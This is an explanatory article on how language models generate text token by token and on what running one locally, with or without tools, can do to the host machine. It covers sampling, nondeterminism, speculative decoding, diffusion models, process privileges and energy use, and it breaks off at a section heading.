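# How a language model generates text, and what power running it gives the model over its host machine

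## The parts of a running language model

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Its makers train it on a very large amount of writing until it predicts well what comes next in a passage. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use such a model to hold a conversation. Most people use models that run on a company's computers and reach them over the internet. Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run at home with free programs such as Ollama or llama.cpp.

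People who run a language model on their own computer for the first time often wonder whether it can do anything to that computer. In the forum thread *Is Ollama the most private/secure way to run AI models locally?*, one user had put a DeepSeek model on a personal file server, the only machine in the house with enough memory for the larger models, and worried that this machine had direct access to all the user's files. The worry seems reasonable, because many models can write working shell commands (lines of text that make a computer copy, delete or send files), and this one was on a machine that held private documents.

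A language model computes numbers, and other software does everything else. Given some text, the network carries out one long calculation, called a forward pass, that produces a score for each token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. A program picks a token from those scores, adds it to the text and starts the calculation again. The calculation does not open files or contact other computers. A model gains power over a machine when someone connects its output to software that acts on it, such as a program that runs a line the model wrote as a command. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, states that "the model never runs anything on its own".

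That answer assumes that the downloaded file holds only numbers, that the program reading it has no flaw a malicious file could exploit, and that the person running the model knows what other software receives the text.

### From the weights file to the tools

What people usually mean by "the model" is a file. Unlike an ordinary app, as the tutorial freeCodeCamp's *Run and Customize LLMs Locally with Ollama* has it, a downloaded model is mainly one very large file of weights, the numbers that training fixed. Its name often ends in .gguf or .safetensors. For a model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each, the file comes to 16 gigabytes, and the compressed versions that most people run at home take roughly a third of that. The weights file is not a program. It sits on the disk like a music recording and does nothing until some other software opens it. (A model's download page may also offer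 code for the user to run alongside the file, which is a separate risk and one subject of the online lesson *Verify model files and code*.)

The inference engine is the program that loads the model's weights into memory, converts the user's text into tokens, runs the forward passes, picks the output tokens and converts them back into text. Programmers wrote it line by line, as they would write a web browser. When a model generates text on someone's computer, the engine is the program that is running. Two common engines are llama.cpp and vLLM, and Ollama packages one for home use.

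The engine outputs a single stream of characters. In recent models, this stream contains the answer, the reasoning that led to it, and sometimes a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that names an operation for other software to carry out. A parser separates these parts. vLLM's *Tool Calling* opens with an example in which a user asks about the weather in San Francisco, and the parser outputs the function name "get_weather" with a location and a temperature unit in labelled fields. Tool call formats vary between models, so whoever starts the server picks a parser to match the model from a list of more than twenty.

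A parser is code, usually a component of a larger program. NVIDIA's *Tool Calling*, which documents its serving software Dynamo, describes how the operator can choose between Dynamo's own parser and the one in the underlying engine. Wherever it runs, a parser only sorts text. llama.cpp's server has an option to turn parsing off, and the same characters, including any tool calls, then arrive as plain content.

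The harness is the program that builds the model's prompts, carries out its tool calls and feeds the results back, repeating this until the task is done. A model and its harness together are an agent. Anthropic describes its own coding agent this way in a glossary: "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." The harness contains no neural network, but it determines what information the model has about its present situation, because that information comes only from the model's context, the tokens it has received or produced so far. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) gives an example from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Before the user's first request reaches the model, the harness inserts a short message with the current folder and the name of the user's command-line program. Without that message, the model would need a tool call to find out which folder it was working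 in.

The last part is the set of tools, the operations that the harness can carry out. Each tool has a description, which goes into the prompt and gives the tool's name, purpose and arguments. The code that does the work stays outside the model. Anthropic states that Claude receives the description and the result but never the implementation. Some tools do very little, such as the weather function in vLLM's example, which returns a fixed sentence with the city's name filled in. Codex's shell tool, by contrast, runs a command and returns the output. Its arguments are the command, the folder and a time limit, and through it the model's text can start nearly any program on the machine.

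Those two tools differ in their side effects, which are changes a computation makes outside the value it returns, such as writing a file, sending an email or opening a network connection. A forward pass returns scores and the weather function returns a sentence, while a shell command may return a line of text and also delete a folder. Anthropic considers side effects one of the main reasons to use a tool, since a model can describe sending an email but needs a tool to send one.

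### Processes and privileges

How much damage a tool or an engine could do depends on the permissions the operating system (Windows, macOS or Linux) gives it, as with any other program. A running program is called a process. Opening a photo viewer starts a process, and closing the viewer ends it. Each process belongs to a user account, normally that of whoever started it, and the operating system uses that account to determine what the process may read, change, start or connect to. Those permissions are the process's privileges. A process normally can't get around this check, because it has to go through the operating system to open a file.

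Take a family computer on which Anna and Ben each have an account. Anna opens the photo viewer. It can display her pictures, and if Ben's folder is private it cannot display his. What surprises many people is how much else the viewer could do. On a typical desktop machine it could read Anna's tax return or erase her documents, because Anna may do those things and the viewer runs as Anna. It does neither, since nobody wrote that into its code. (Phones, and some desktop systems, hold each app to a narrower set of files.)

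Like the photo viewer, an inference engine usually has far wider privileges than it needs. If Anna starts one from her own account, the operating system would typically let it open her tax return. The short answer at the beginning describes what the engine's code does, which is to read a weights file, take in text and give out text, not what the operating system allows it to do. The owner of the file server was right that the program sat next to all those files and that this mattered.

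A new process normally has the same account and permissions as the process that started it. For example, llama.cpp's server can launch small helper programs that supply tools. In an edit to llama.cpp's *doc*, the developers removed a sample helper from a page that people copy from, noting that such helpers are "spawned with the privileges of llama-server". The shell that a coding agent opens also inherits the agent's permissions. Anthropic writes in *How Claude Code works*, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." Operators can narrow this access with a sandbox, which restricts a process to listed files, commands and network addresses, and with settings that make the agent ask before it acts.

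### The inference host and the tool host

"The computer the model runs on" can mean two different machines. The inference host holds the weights in memory and computes the forward passes. The tool host runs the commands that the model requests. With a local agent, one computer is both.

Codex normally runs partly on the user's laptop and partly on OpenAI's servers. Bolin explains that the harness on the laptop sends each prompt to the servers as a web request. The servers run the model and return labelled items, one of which may be a tool call. If so, the harness runs the command as a new process on the laptop, adds the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. The command can change files on the laptop even though the model's weights never reach it.

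The division between the two hosts is largely a setting. Codex can be configured to send its prompts to any server with the same interface, so a user could run the engine on the laptop itself and have one host instead of two. A change to llama.cpp's *server* also lets an engine on one machine run its tools on another over ssh, the standard method for logging in to a remote computer. The developers caution that this only moves the tools and does not contain them, since they can still do whatever the account on the remote machine can do.

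One agent may have several tool hosts at once. Anthropic runs some of Claude's tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, while the shell and file-editing tools run wherever the customer's application does. The risk to a particular computer therefore depends on which tools run on it and under which account, whether or not the weights are there too.

### Three example deployments

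Three set-ups are enough to show how these parts combine.

Deployment A is an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters (another word for weights), such as Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, in a chat window on the user's own computer, with no tools. llama.cpp's server program provides this setup by default. According to *llama-server*, its August 2026 Debian manual page, the default settings give a chat page in the browser, an address that only the same computer can reach, and no tools.

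Deployment B is the same model behind a server that parses tool calls. vLLM's example is almost identical, using Llama 3.1 8B and a parser for that model family's format. The server returns the function's name and arguments to the program that sent the request, but runs no function itself. According to vLLM, the caller is responsible for handling the call. In the example, a short script on the user's side looks up the function by name and runs it in the script's last line.

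Deployment C is a coding agent, such as Codex or Claude Code, that has a shell on the user's laptop and a model running on a provider's servers.

| | A: local chat | B: tool-call server | C: coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference host | user's computer | user's computer | provider's servers |
| Parser | has no tool calls to extract | in the server | at the provider |
| Harness | chat window, which only displays text | the program that sent the request, if it acts on calls | Codex or Claude Code, on the laptop |
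| Tools | none | whatever functions that program contains | shell, file editing and others |
| Tool host | none | machine running that program | user's laptop |

Suppose the user asks each one to list the files in their Downloads folder. In A, the model may explain how to open the folder, or it may invent a plausible list of files. Either way, no program has read the folder. If the model writes the correct command, the chat window displays it as text, and it doesn't run unless the user copies it into a terminal and runs it there.

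In B, suppose the calling program has offered a function for listing folders. The server sends back that function's name and the path to the Downloads folder. The calling program can then run the function, ask the user to approve the call, or discard it. So if two people run identical servers with identical weights, one could see the folder's contents while the other sees only unused structured text.

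In C, the provider returns a call to the shell tool containing the command, and the harness runs it on the laptop as the user, within whatever sandbox and approval settings are in force. The harness then adds the file names to the context and sends them to the provider with the next request. So in C, unlike in A, what the tool reads leaves the laptop, even when the command changes nothing.

The difference between B and an agent can be very small. Debian also lists an option that switches on tools inside llama-server, including ones that read files, write files and execute shell commands. The option is experimental and off by default, and the manual tells users to leave it off in untrusted environments. With it on, the weights file is still identical to the one in A, but the tools run directly on the machine that holds it unless the operator sets up a separate environment for them.

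## Generating text one token at a time

In deployment A, the local chat model without tools, an answer appears on the screen a few letters at a time because the engine runs the whole network once for every token. Researchers call such models autoregressive, meaning each new token depends on the tokens before it. According to The Decoder's *ByteDance's "iLLaDA" is a diffusion language model that keeps up with Qwen2.5*, nearly all well-known models work this way, including GPT, Claude and Qwen.

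### The loop

The engine first cuts the prompt into tokens and replaces each one with its number in the vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens the model handles. Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) gives a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens for one recent model. A common word usually has its own token, while a rare one splits into several. In a chat, the engine also inserts marker tokens that show where the user's message ends and the reply begins. All of this is ordinary table lookup and does not involve the network.

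The engine then runs a forward pass, which takes the list of token numbers and returns a raw score, or logit, for every token in a vocabulary of, say, 262,000. A higher logit means a likelier next token, but logits can be negative and don't add up to a fixed total, so the softmax function turns them into probabilities, which are positive and add up to 1. Before applying softmax, the engine divides the logits by the temperature, a setting that controls how much the likeliest tokens dominate. It may then drop unlikely tokens using rules called top-k and top-p. Finally, it picks one of the remaining tokens using a random number, adds it to the end of the list and runs the next forward pass on the longer list.

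In pseudocode, the whole procedure takes ten lines:

```
tokens = tokenize(prompt)
limit = length(tokens) + max_new_tokens
while length(tokens) < limit:
    logits = forward_pass(weights, tokens)
    probs = softmax(logits / temperature)
    probs = cut_list(probs, top_k, top_p)    # optional
    next = pick(probs, random_number())
    if next == stop_token: break
    append(tokens, next)
return detokenize(the new tokens)
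```

The loop ends when the engine picks the stop token or reaches the length limit. The stop token is an entry in the vocabulary that marked the end of a reply in the training text, and the network computes a score for it as for any other token. If the engine reaches the limit first, the answer may break off in the middle of a sentence. Either way, the engine's code ends the reply. If a programmer deleted the check for the stop token, the engine would keep adding tokens up to the limit, and a chat model would often go on to write the user's next message.

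The network appears only in the fourth line, as a function that takes and returns numbers. Programmers wrote the other nine lines. Agents run this inference repeatedly (Franceschelli and Musolesi, *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, 2026), and the loop outputs their tool calls as ordinary tokens.

### Why "pre-computed probabilities" is wrong

At every step, the engine computes the probabilities afresh from the exact text so far and the weights, which were fixed in training. Popular explanations often describe this, wrongly, as looking up pre-computed probabilities. Similarly, someone who knows the formula 3x + 2 can work out its value at 17 without having stored that value.

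An older kind of language model, the bigram model, stores a table of how often each token follows every other token. Generating text with it "amounts to a table lookup", as Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022) write in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*. For a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens, that table would have about 69 billion entries, which is large but possible. A modern model takes thousands of earlier tokens into account, and no table could cover all their possible combinations. Even for contexts of only ten tokens, the table would need about 10^54 rows, roughly ten thousand times the number of atoms in the Earth.

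One consequence is that the probabilities for a prompt don't exist until someone runs the model on it. Searching the weights file for a sentence that the model might write would normally find nothing, since the file contains no list of answers. (Engines do keep intermediate results for the earlier tokens of a conversation, in a key-value cache, so that they needn't repeat that work at every step.)

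### The probability of a whole text

The loop handles one token at a time, but it also defines a probability for every possible text. Write x₁ to x_T for the tokens of a text. The chain rule of probability then gives

$$p(x_1, \dots, x_T) = p(x_1)\, p(x_2 \mid x_1) \cdots p(x_T \mid x_1, \dots, x_{T-1})$$

In words, the probability of the text is the probability of its first token, times the probability of its second token given the first, and so on to the end. With a prompt z in front, every factor also depends on z:

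$$p(x_1, \dots, x_T \mid z) = p(x_1 \mid z)\, p(x_2 \mid x_1, z) \cdots p(x_T \mid x_1, \dots, x_{T-1}, z)$$

*Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out two drawbacks of working through this product from left to right. Generation time grows in proportion to the length of the reply, and the engine has to commit to each token before it generates the later ones.

Because the loop commits to one token at a time and never compares whole replies, an engine that always takes the likeliest next token, with no randomness, doesn't necessarily return the model's likeliest reply. Suppose a reply has two tokens. The first is "green" with probability 0.6 or "black" with probability 0.4. After "green", the likeliest token is "tea", at 0.5. After "black", it is "coffee", at 0.9. This engine writes "green tea", which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, even though "black coffee" has a probability of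 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

The product also shrinks quickly as the reply gets longer. If every token in a 500-token reply had a probability of 0.9, the whole reply would have a probability of about 10^-23. Any particular long reply is therefore extremely unlikely when the engine picks tokens at random, so two users who ask the same question will hardly ever get the same one.

### One step with four tokens

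To see the arithmetic of a single step, imagine a vocabulary of only four tokens and the prompt "Every morning she drinks". The forward pass returns these logits: 2 for "tea", 1 for "coffee", 0 for "water" and -1 for "milk". With zᵢ for the logit of token i and T for the temperature, softmax gives

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At temperature 1, the four exponentials are 7.389, 2.718, 1 and 0.368, which add up to 11.475. The probability of "tea" is 7.389 / 11.475, or about 0.644. The table gives the other probabilities and the results at a lower and a higher temperature, and its last column shows what remains after a top-p cut.

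| Token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 1, top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 2 | 0.865 | 0.644 | 0.455 | 0.665 |
| coffee | 1 | 0.117 | 0.237 | 0.276 | 0.245 |
| water | 0 | 0.016 | 0.087 | 0.167 | 0.090 |
| milk | -1 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.102 | removed |

Only the gaps between the logits matter, so logits of 102, 101, 100 and 99 would give the same probabilities. At temperature 1, a gap of 1 makes a token about 2.7 times as likely as the one below it. At temperature 0.5, the same gap counts double and makes the token about 7.4 times as likely. High temperatures flatten the differences. In a real vocabulary, this makes many thousands of unsuitable tokens each slightly more likely, and their combined probability grows enough that text at a temperature of 2 or more is often incoherent. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so engines instead take the token with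 the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding. It tends to give dull, repetitive text in open-ended writing.

Top-k and top-p remove the unlikely tokens altogether. Top-k keeps a fixed number of tokens. With k = 2, "tea" and "coffee" remain, and the engine rescales them so that they add up to 1 again, at 0.731 and 0.269. Top-p keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total. With p = 0.9 at temperature 1, "tea" and "coffee" come to 0.881, which is not enough. Adding "water" brings the total to 0.968, so the engine keeps three tokens and rescales them to 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The number of tokens that top-p keeps depends on how the probabilities are spread. At temperature 0.5, "tea" and "coffee" already reach 0.982, and "water" drops out as well. (Engines differ in whether they apply the temperature before or after these cuts, so the same settings can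 give slightly different results in two programs.)

To pick a token, the engine draws a random number between 0 and 1. Each remaining token covers a part of that range as long as its probability. For the three tokens in the last column, "tea" covers 0 to 0.665, "coffee" covers 0.665 to 0.910, and "water" covers the rest. A draw of 0.70 therefore selects "coffee". The prompt is now "Every morning she drinks coffee", and the next forward pass begins.

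If the user had set top-k to 2, "tea" would have covered every value up to 0.731, and the same draw of 0.70 would have picked "tea". The network's output is the same in both cases, so the word changes only because of a setting in the engine. Leviathan and colleagues observe that temperature, top-k, top-p and greedy decoding are all ordinary random sampling from an adjusted set of probabilities. Greedy decoding, for instance, gives the top token a probability of 1.

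### Where the random number comes from

A forward pass normally contains no random step, so running the network again on "Every morning she drinks" gives the same logits of 2, 1, 0 and -1. The engine then draws a number from a random number generator, like the one that shuffles the cards in computer solitaire. If it draws 0.30 this time instead of 0.70, the next token is "tea".

An engine can make its random numbers repeatable. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, a post about the inference engine SGLang, describes a setting that lets the user supply a seed with each request, a number from which the engine computes all its random draws. The method differs from the draw above but gives each token the same probability. For each candidate token, the engine computes a random number u between 0 and 1 from the seed, turns it into -ln(-ln u) and adds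 the result to the token's logit. It then picks the token with the highest sum. If the values of u are 0.2 for "tea", 0.8 for "coffee", 0.5 for "water" and 0.6 for "milk", the sums are 1.52, 2.50, 0.37 and -0.33, and the engine picks "coffee". Over many seeds, it picks "tea" 64.4% of the time, "coffee" 23.7%, and so on, matching the softmax probabilities. The same prompt with the same seed gives the same pick each time, even at a temperature above 0.

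The network therefore affects the choice of token only through the scores it returns. The drawn token then becomes part of the network's context in the next forward pass.

### Different answers at temperature 0

At temperature 0 the engine draws no random number, so the same prompt should always give the same answer, but in practice it often doesn't. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and colleagues, September 2025) traces the variation to a more mundane cause than the ones users sometimes suspect, such as the provider changing the model or the model learning from earlier conversations.

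In one experiment, Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, answered the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, writing 1,000 tokens each time. It produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the 103rd token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". From then on the contexts differed, so the later probabilities differed too, and further splits followed.

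The differences begin with rounding. Computers store most numbers with a fixed number of digits, so when they add a very large number to a very small one, the small one can be lost to rounding. The order of additions therefore affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) - 10^20 gives 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 - 10^20) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab took a list of eight numbers that should add up to zero, shuffled it 10,000 times and got 102 different sums. A forward pass adds up very long lists of numbers, so any change in the order can change the last digits of a logit. This usually makes no difference, but when the top two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one ranks first.

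The operations in a normal forward pass don't depend on which part of the graphics chip finishes first. Many engineers had blamed inconsistent results on the chip's thousands of parallel calculations, which might finish in a different order each time. Thinking Machines Lab tested that explanation by multiplying the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a graphics chip, and the results agreed to the last bit.

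The number of requests in a batch does vary. To use the chip efficiently, a server processes requests from several users in one forward pass. The batch size affects how the software divides the sums among the parts of the chip, and so the order of the additions. Other users' text doesn't leak into the answer, but the number of other users can change the last digits of the computed numbers. Replaying the same requests in the same batches would produce the same answers, but each user sees only their own request, so the result looks random to them.

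Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by rewriting the operations that add up long lists of numbers, so that the order of addition is the same for every batch size. With the new versions, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but the fix made generation slower. On a server with one graphics chip and a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, a test of 1,000 short requests took 26 seconds with vLLM's default settings and 55 seconds with the first version of the fix. After the team improved one of the operations, the test took 42 seconds, about 61.5% longer than with the default settings.

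SGLang's developers built on this work and reduced the slowdown. LMSYS reports an average slowdown of 34.35% with the two faster of three implementations, and most individual tests fell between 25% and 45%. This average isn't directly comparable with Thinking Machines Lab's, because LMSYS timed 256 requests with long inputs and outputs, while Thinking Machines Lab timed short replies. In one test, LMSYS ran prompts cut from the same long text 50 times in randomly mixed batches, and in normal mode the engine produced as many as 18 different outputs for one prompt. In deterministic mode, it produced a single output in every test. Because deterministic mode is slower, LMSYS still recommends it mainly for debugging and for experiments that others need to repeat.

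Deployment A usually has only one user and one request at a time, so the batch size rarely changes. Some variation is still possible, because the engine may process a long prompt in one piece or in several, or reuse work from an earlier request. Thinking Machines Lab found that these choices can also change the order of additions.

### Speculative decoding

One forward pass per token is slow, often because of memory access rather than arithmetic. The chip has to fetch the weights from memory again for every pass, which takes much of its time. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model guesses several tokens and a large model checks them in one pass. Leviathan and colleagues introduced the technique in 2022, and engines such as vLLM and SGLang now include it.

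The method works because a forward pass can return scores for the next token after every position in a text, not just the last. Suppose the small model, called the draft model, guesses five tokens using the ordinary loop. The engine adds these to the text and runs the large model once, which gives the large model's probabilities at each of the five guessed positions and at the one after them. The engine then goes through the guesses from left to right and decides which to keep.

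The rule for keeping a guess ensures that the output follows the large model's probabilities exactly. The engine compares the draft model's probability for the guessed token, q, with the large model's, p. If p is at least as high as q, it keeps the token. Otherwise it keeps the token with probability p/q. At the first rejection, it throws away the later guesses and draws a replacement from a corrected set of probabilities. To get this set, it subtracts each token's draft-model probability from its large-model probability, replaces negative results with zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. If the engine keeps all five guesses, it picks a sixth token from the large model's last set of probabilities.

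The four-token example shows why this works. Suppose the draft model gives "tea" 0.5, "coffee" 0.4, and "water" and "milk" 0.05 each.

| Token | Large model (p) | Draft model (q) | Guessed and kept | Picked after a rejection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.644 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.144 | 0.644 |
| coffee | 0.237 | 0.400 | 0.237 | 0 | 0.237 |
| water | 0.087 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.037 | 0.087 |
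| milk | 0.032 | 0.050 | 0.032 | 0 | 0.032 |

The draft model guesses "coffee" too often, 40% of the time. The engine keeps that guess in 0.237 / 0.4, or about 59%, of cases, which brings "coffee" down to exactly the large model's probability of 0.237. The draft model guesses "tea" too rarely, and the replacements make up the shortfall of 0.144. In general, if the large model gives a token probability p and the draft model gives it q, the chance of guessing the token and keeping it is the smaller of p and q. The replacement step adds p − q when p is larger, so the total is always p. Because p and q each add up to 1 over the vocabulary, the total excess equals the total shortfall, and rejections occur exactly as often as replacements are needed.

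A poor draft model leads to more rejections and less speed, but the probabilities of the final text are still those of the large model. The large model adds at least one token per pass, so it never needs more passes than the ordinary loop. The engine can also apply temperature and top-p to both models' probabilities before comparing them. At temperature 0, the engine keeps a guess only if it is the large model's top token, so the text should be the same as without the draft model. However, checking several tokens at once changes the shape of the calculation, so the rounding differences described above may still change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first.

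How much time this saves depends on how often the guesses survive. If the engine keeps each guess with probability α and the draft model makes γ guesses, a pass of the large model yields on average

$$\frac{1 - \alpha^{\gamma+1}}{1 - \alpha}$$

tokens. With α = 0.8 and five guesses, that is about 3.7 tokens per pass. In return, the chip does about 1.6 times as much arithmetic in total, since it has wasted its work on the rejected tokens. Leviathan and colleagues give an example sentence about the Japanese stock market that has 38 tokens and took 9 passes of the larger model. On T5-XXL, a model with 11 billion parameters, they measured a speed-up of two to three times. Even a bigram table, the lookup model mentioned earlier, made translation 1.25 times faster when it served as the draft model. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* puts the usual yield today at three to six tokens per pass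 with drafts of eight tokens.

With speculative decoding, the inference engine usually loads a second set of weights into the host's memory. This doesn't give the generated text any new way to affect the rest of the machine.

### Diffusion language models

A small but growing family of models does not generate text strictly from left to right. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) describes how they work. The engine starts with a block of placeholder or random tokens. Each forward pass returns scores for every position in the block, and the engine fills in the positions where the model is most confident. It then runs the network on the updated block, repeating the process until the block is complete. Image generators that turn random noise into a picture over several steps use the same idea. For longer texts, most of these models write one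 block after another from left to right.

Because the engine picks many tokens in the same pass, and none of those picks depends on the others, it can produce something like "she sell", where "she sells" or "they sell" would each have been fine. Many newer models can therefore revise a token in a later pass, which the ordinary loop can't do. *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) recorded when DiffusionGemma, Google's open-weight diffusion model, settled each token across 686 prompts. The model settled about 13 to 26 tokens at a time and still tended to go from left to right inside a block.

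DiffusionGemma shows the advantages and drawbacks of this approach. Google DeepMind made it by further training Gemma 4 26B, an autoregressive model, and it can still run one token at a time. With diffusion, it writes a block of 256 tokens in about 12 passes on average, or some 20 tokens per pass. According to The Decoder's *Google's new open model DiffusionGemma generates text from noise*, a compressed version fits in 18 gigabytes of graphics memory, which some home computers have. The table gives the technical report's scores on four tests, where each model wrote out its reasoning before answering, and the speeds on one graphics chip. Gemma 4 ran with speculative decoding.

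| | DiffusionGemma | DiffusionGemma, one token at a time | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 69.1 | 84.2 | 88.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 73.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 |
| LiveCodeBench-V6 (programming) | 69.1 | 71.4 | 77.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 96.3 | 96.6 | 96.7 |
| Tokens per second | 1,479 | 204 | 303 |

DiffusionGemma is nearly five times as fast as Gemma 4 and about as good at school mathematics, but it falls well behind on the harder tests. Much of the loss seems to come from writing in parallel, since the same weights do better one token at a time (middle column). The speed advantage depends on having few users, because above roughly 32 simultaneous requests the autoregressive model produces more text in total. Google recommends DiffusionGemma when a quick response matters more than quality.

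Inception sells a diffusion model called Mercury, and NVIDIA has released open-weight ones. Results from iLLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model from Renmin University and ByteDance, suggest that the gap may be smaller when developers train a diffusion model from scratch. Before fine-tuning, iLLaDA averaged 63.9 points on a set of standard tests, against 63.3 for Qwen2.5 7B, an older autoregressive model of similar size. After fine-tuning, it scored 67.1 against Qwen2.5's 77.1, and iLLaDA's developers attribute the difference to a training stage that only Qwen2.5 had. Kuleshov and colleagues, who developed several of the methods in use and are optimistic about them, acknowledge that nobody has yet built a diffusion model with the size, computing power and training data of the leading autoregressive ones.

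Using a diffusion model changes little for the host machine. The model's forward pass still takes numbers and returns scores, and the engine supplies the random starting tokens, chooses which positions to fill and converts the finished block into text. That text can contain a tool call, and Google DeepMind tested DiffusionGemma on simulated customer-service tasks that require tool calls.

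## What running the model changes on the host machine

Running a model without tools uses memory, electricity and time on the host machine, and usually leaves a saved copy of the conversation. Deployment A, the local chat model, is the clearest example because no software there acts on what the model writes. Its inference engine is an ordinary process that does only a few things.

### What the process does

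When the user starts llama.cpp's server, the engine opens the weights file and reads it without changing it, whichever loading mode it uses. In one mode, memory mapping, the operating system makes the file appear as part of the process's memory and reads each piece from the disk when the engine needs it. Debian's manual page also lists a mode that reads the file directly and one that keeps the weights in memory even when space runs short.

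The user can also name a model on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish open models. llama.cpp then downloads the file itself, according to *Inference of Meta's LLaMA model (and others) in pure C/C++*. The download opens a network connection and writes a new file to the disk before the model has produced any tokens.

The engine then reserves memory for its intermediate results, copies the weights to the graphics card if there is one, opens an address on the same computer where the chat page can reach it, and waits for a message. When one arrives, the engine runs the forward passes on the graphics processor and sends the answer to the browser piece by piece. The chat page normally saves the conversation so the user can return to it. The engine may also keep a log. *llama cli*, a guide to llama.cpp's command-line program, describes an option that writes the log to a file the user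 chooses.

| On the host | What determines it | Can the choice of tokens change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the weights file | user's choice of model and loading mode | no |
| Reserving memory | size of the model and the context setting | no, if the engine reserves it all at the start |
| Opening a local address | settings | no |
| Running the graphics processor | engine's code | only how long it runs |
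| Text on the screen | the tokens | yes, its content and length |
| Saved conversation or log | chat page and settings | only the text inside it |
| Time, electricity and heat | hardware and number of tokens | yes, through the length |

The tokens affect what a log contains, but the settings determine whether there is a log and where it is. If the model writes "I have saved this as notes.txt", those words appear on the screen and perhaps in the log, but no such file appears on the disk. Chat models without tools sometimes make false claims like this.

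### Time and energy

The model affects how long an answer is through the score each forward pass gives the stop token. Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens, the engine produces 50 tokens per second and the graphics card draws 300 watts. The answer then takes 20 seconds and uses 300 × 20 = 6,000 joules, or about 1.7 watt-hours. A 10-watt light bulb uses that much energy in ten minutes.

Many home computers use less. *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (Zähl, Dalipaj and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models under Ollama on one consumer graphics card, an RTX 4060 Ti, giving each model the same 15 prompts three times and reading the card's power draw twice a second. The models with 7 billion weights wrote about 57 tokens per second at 118 to 130 watts and used roughly 2.4 to 2.5 joules per token. At that rate, 1,000 tokens take about 0.7 watt-hours, not counting the rest of the computer.

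In the same measurements, energy use depended heavily on the length of the output. Qwen3.5 0.8B, a very small model, has a reasoning mode in which it writes out long intermediate steps before it answers. It used 0.62 joules per token with the mode off and 0.64 with it on, but the energy for an average prompt rose from 319 to 2,244 joules because the model wrote about seven times as many tokens. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) reports that on NVIDIA's H100 and H200, two of the larger chips that data centres use, longer answers could lower the energy per token but still raised the energy for the whole request.

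A length limit caps all of this. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the answer in the example can't take more than 20 seconds or 1.7 watt-hours. Some programs, such as llama.cpp's command-line program, set no limit by default (a value of -1). Without a limit, a model that never gave the stop token a high enough score would keep the graphics card busy until the user stopped it, using 0.3 kilowatt-hours every hour in this example. A log of the text would grow by only about 17 megabytes a day, at four characters per token.

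### What remains after an answer

The largest thing the engine builds up during a conversation is the key-value cache, which holds intermediate results. A network such as Llama is a stack of layers, and in each layer the calculation for a new token draws on all the earlier ones. Each layer has several parallel units, called heads, and each head has its own two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. The key helps determine how much an earlier token matters to a later one, and the value holds the information that the later calculation uses.

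The size of the cache follows from the design of the model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 32 layers and 8 key-value heads for the version with 8 billion weights. Each key or value has 128 numbers per head, and each number usually takes two bytes. For one token, that gives

$$2 \times 32 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2\ \text{bytes} = 131{,}072\ \text{bytes} = 128\ \text{KiB}$$

where the first 2 stands for the key and the value, and a KiB is 1,024 bytes. A context of 8,192 tokens therefore needs exactly 1 GiB. The longest context that Llama 3.1 supports, 131,072 tokens, would need 16 GiB, about as much as the uncompressed weights. Meta reduced the figure by using 8 key-value heads in a model with 32 attention heads. With 32 of each, the cache would be four times as large.

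The engine often keeps the cache after an answer so that it can respond to a follow-up question sooner. If the cache is lost, the engine can compute it again from the text. The cache disappears when the process ends, unless the user has told the engine to save it to a file. Even without such a request, the operating system may move some of the process's memory into a swap file on disk when memory runs short. This can include parts of the cache and pieces of the conversation.

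Running the model doesn't change its weights, so a copy of the file made before the first conversation would still match it byte for byte after the thousandth. No forward pass runs between requests, so a model can't continue working on a question overnight. In the tests by Zähl and colleagues, the graphics card drew 12 to 26 watts with a model loaded and no request to process, but that power only kept the card and its memory switched on.

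Many chat programs nevertheless have a "memory" feature. The program saves a note, such as that the user is a vegetarian, and inserts it into the prompt of later conversations. The network processes the note like any other context. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes to a model's weights from changes to the prompts, memory and tools around it, and describes the latter as typically faster and easier to reverse. Deleting the note removes it from all later prompts, but there is no simple way to delete one fact from a file of 8 billion weights. Agents also depend on stored text, because the harness resends the conversation with each request.

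### Models that update their weights during use

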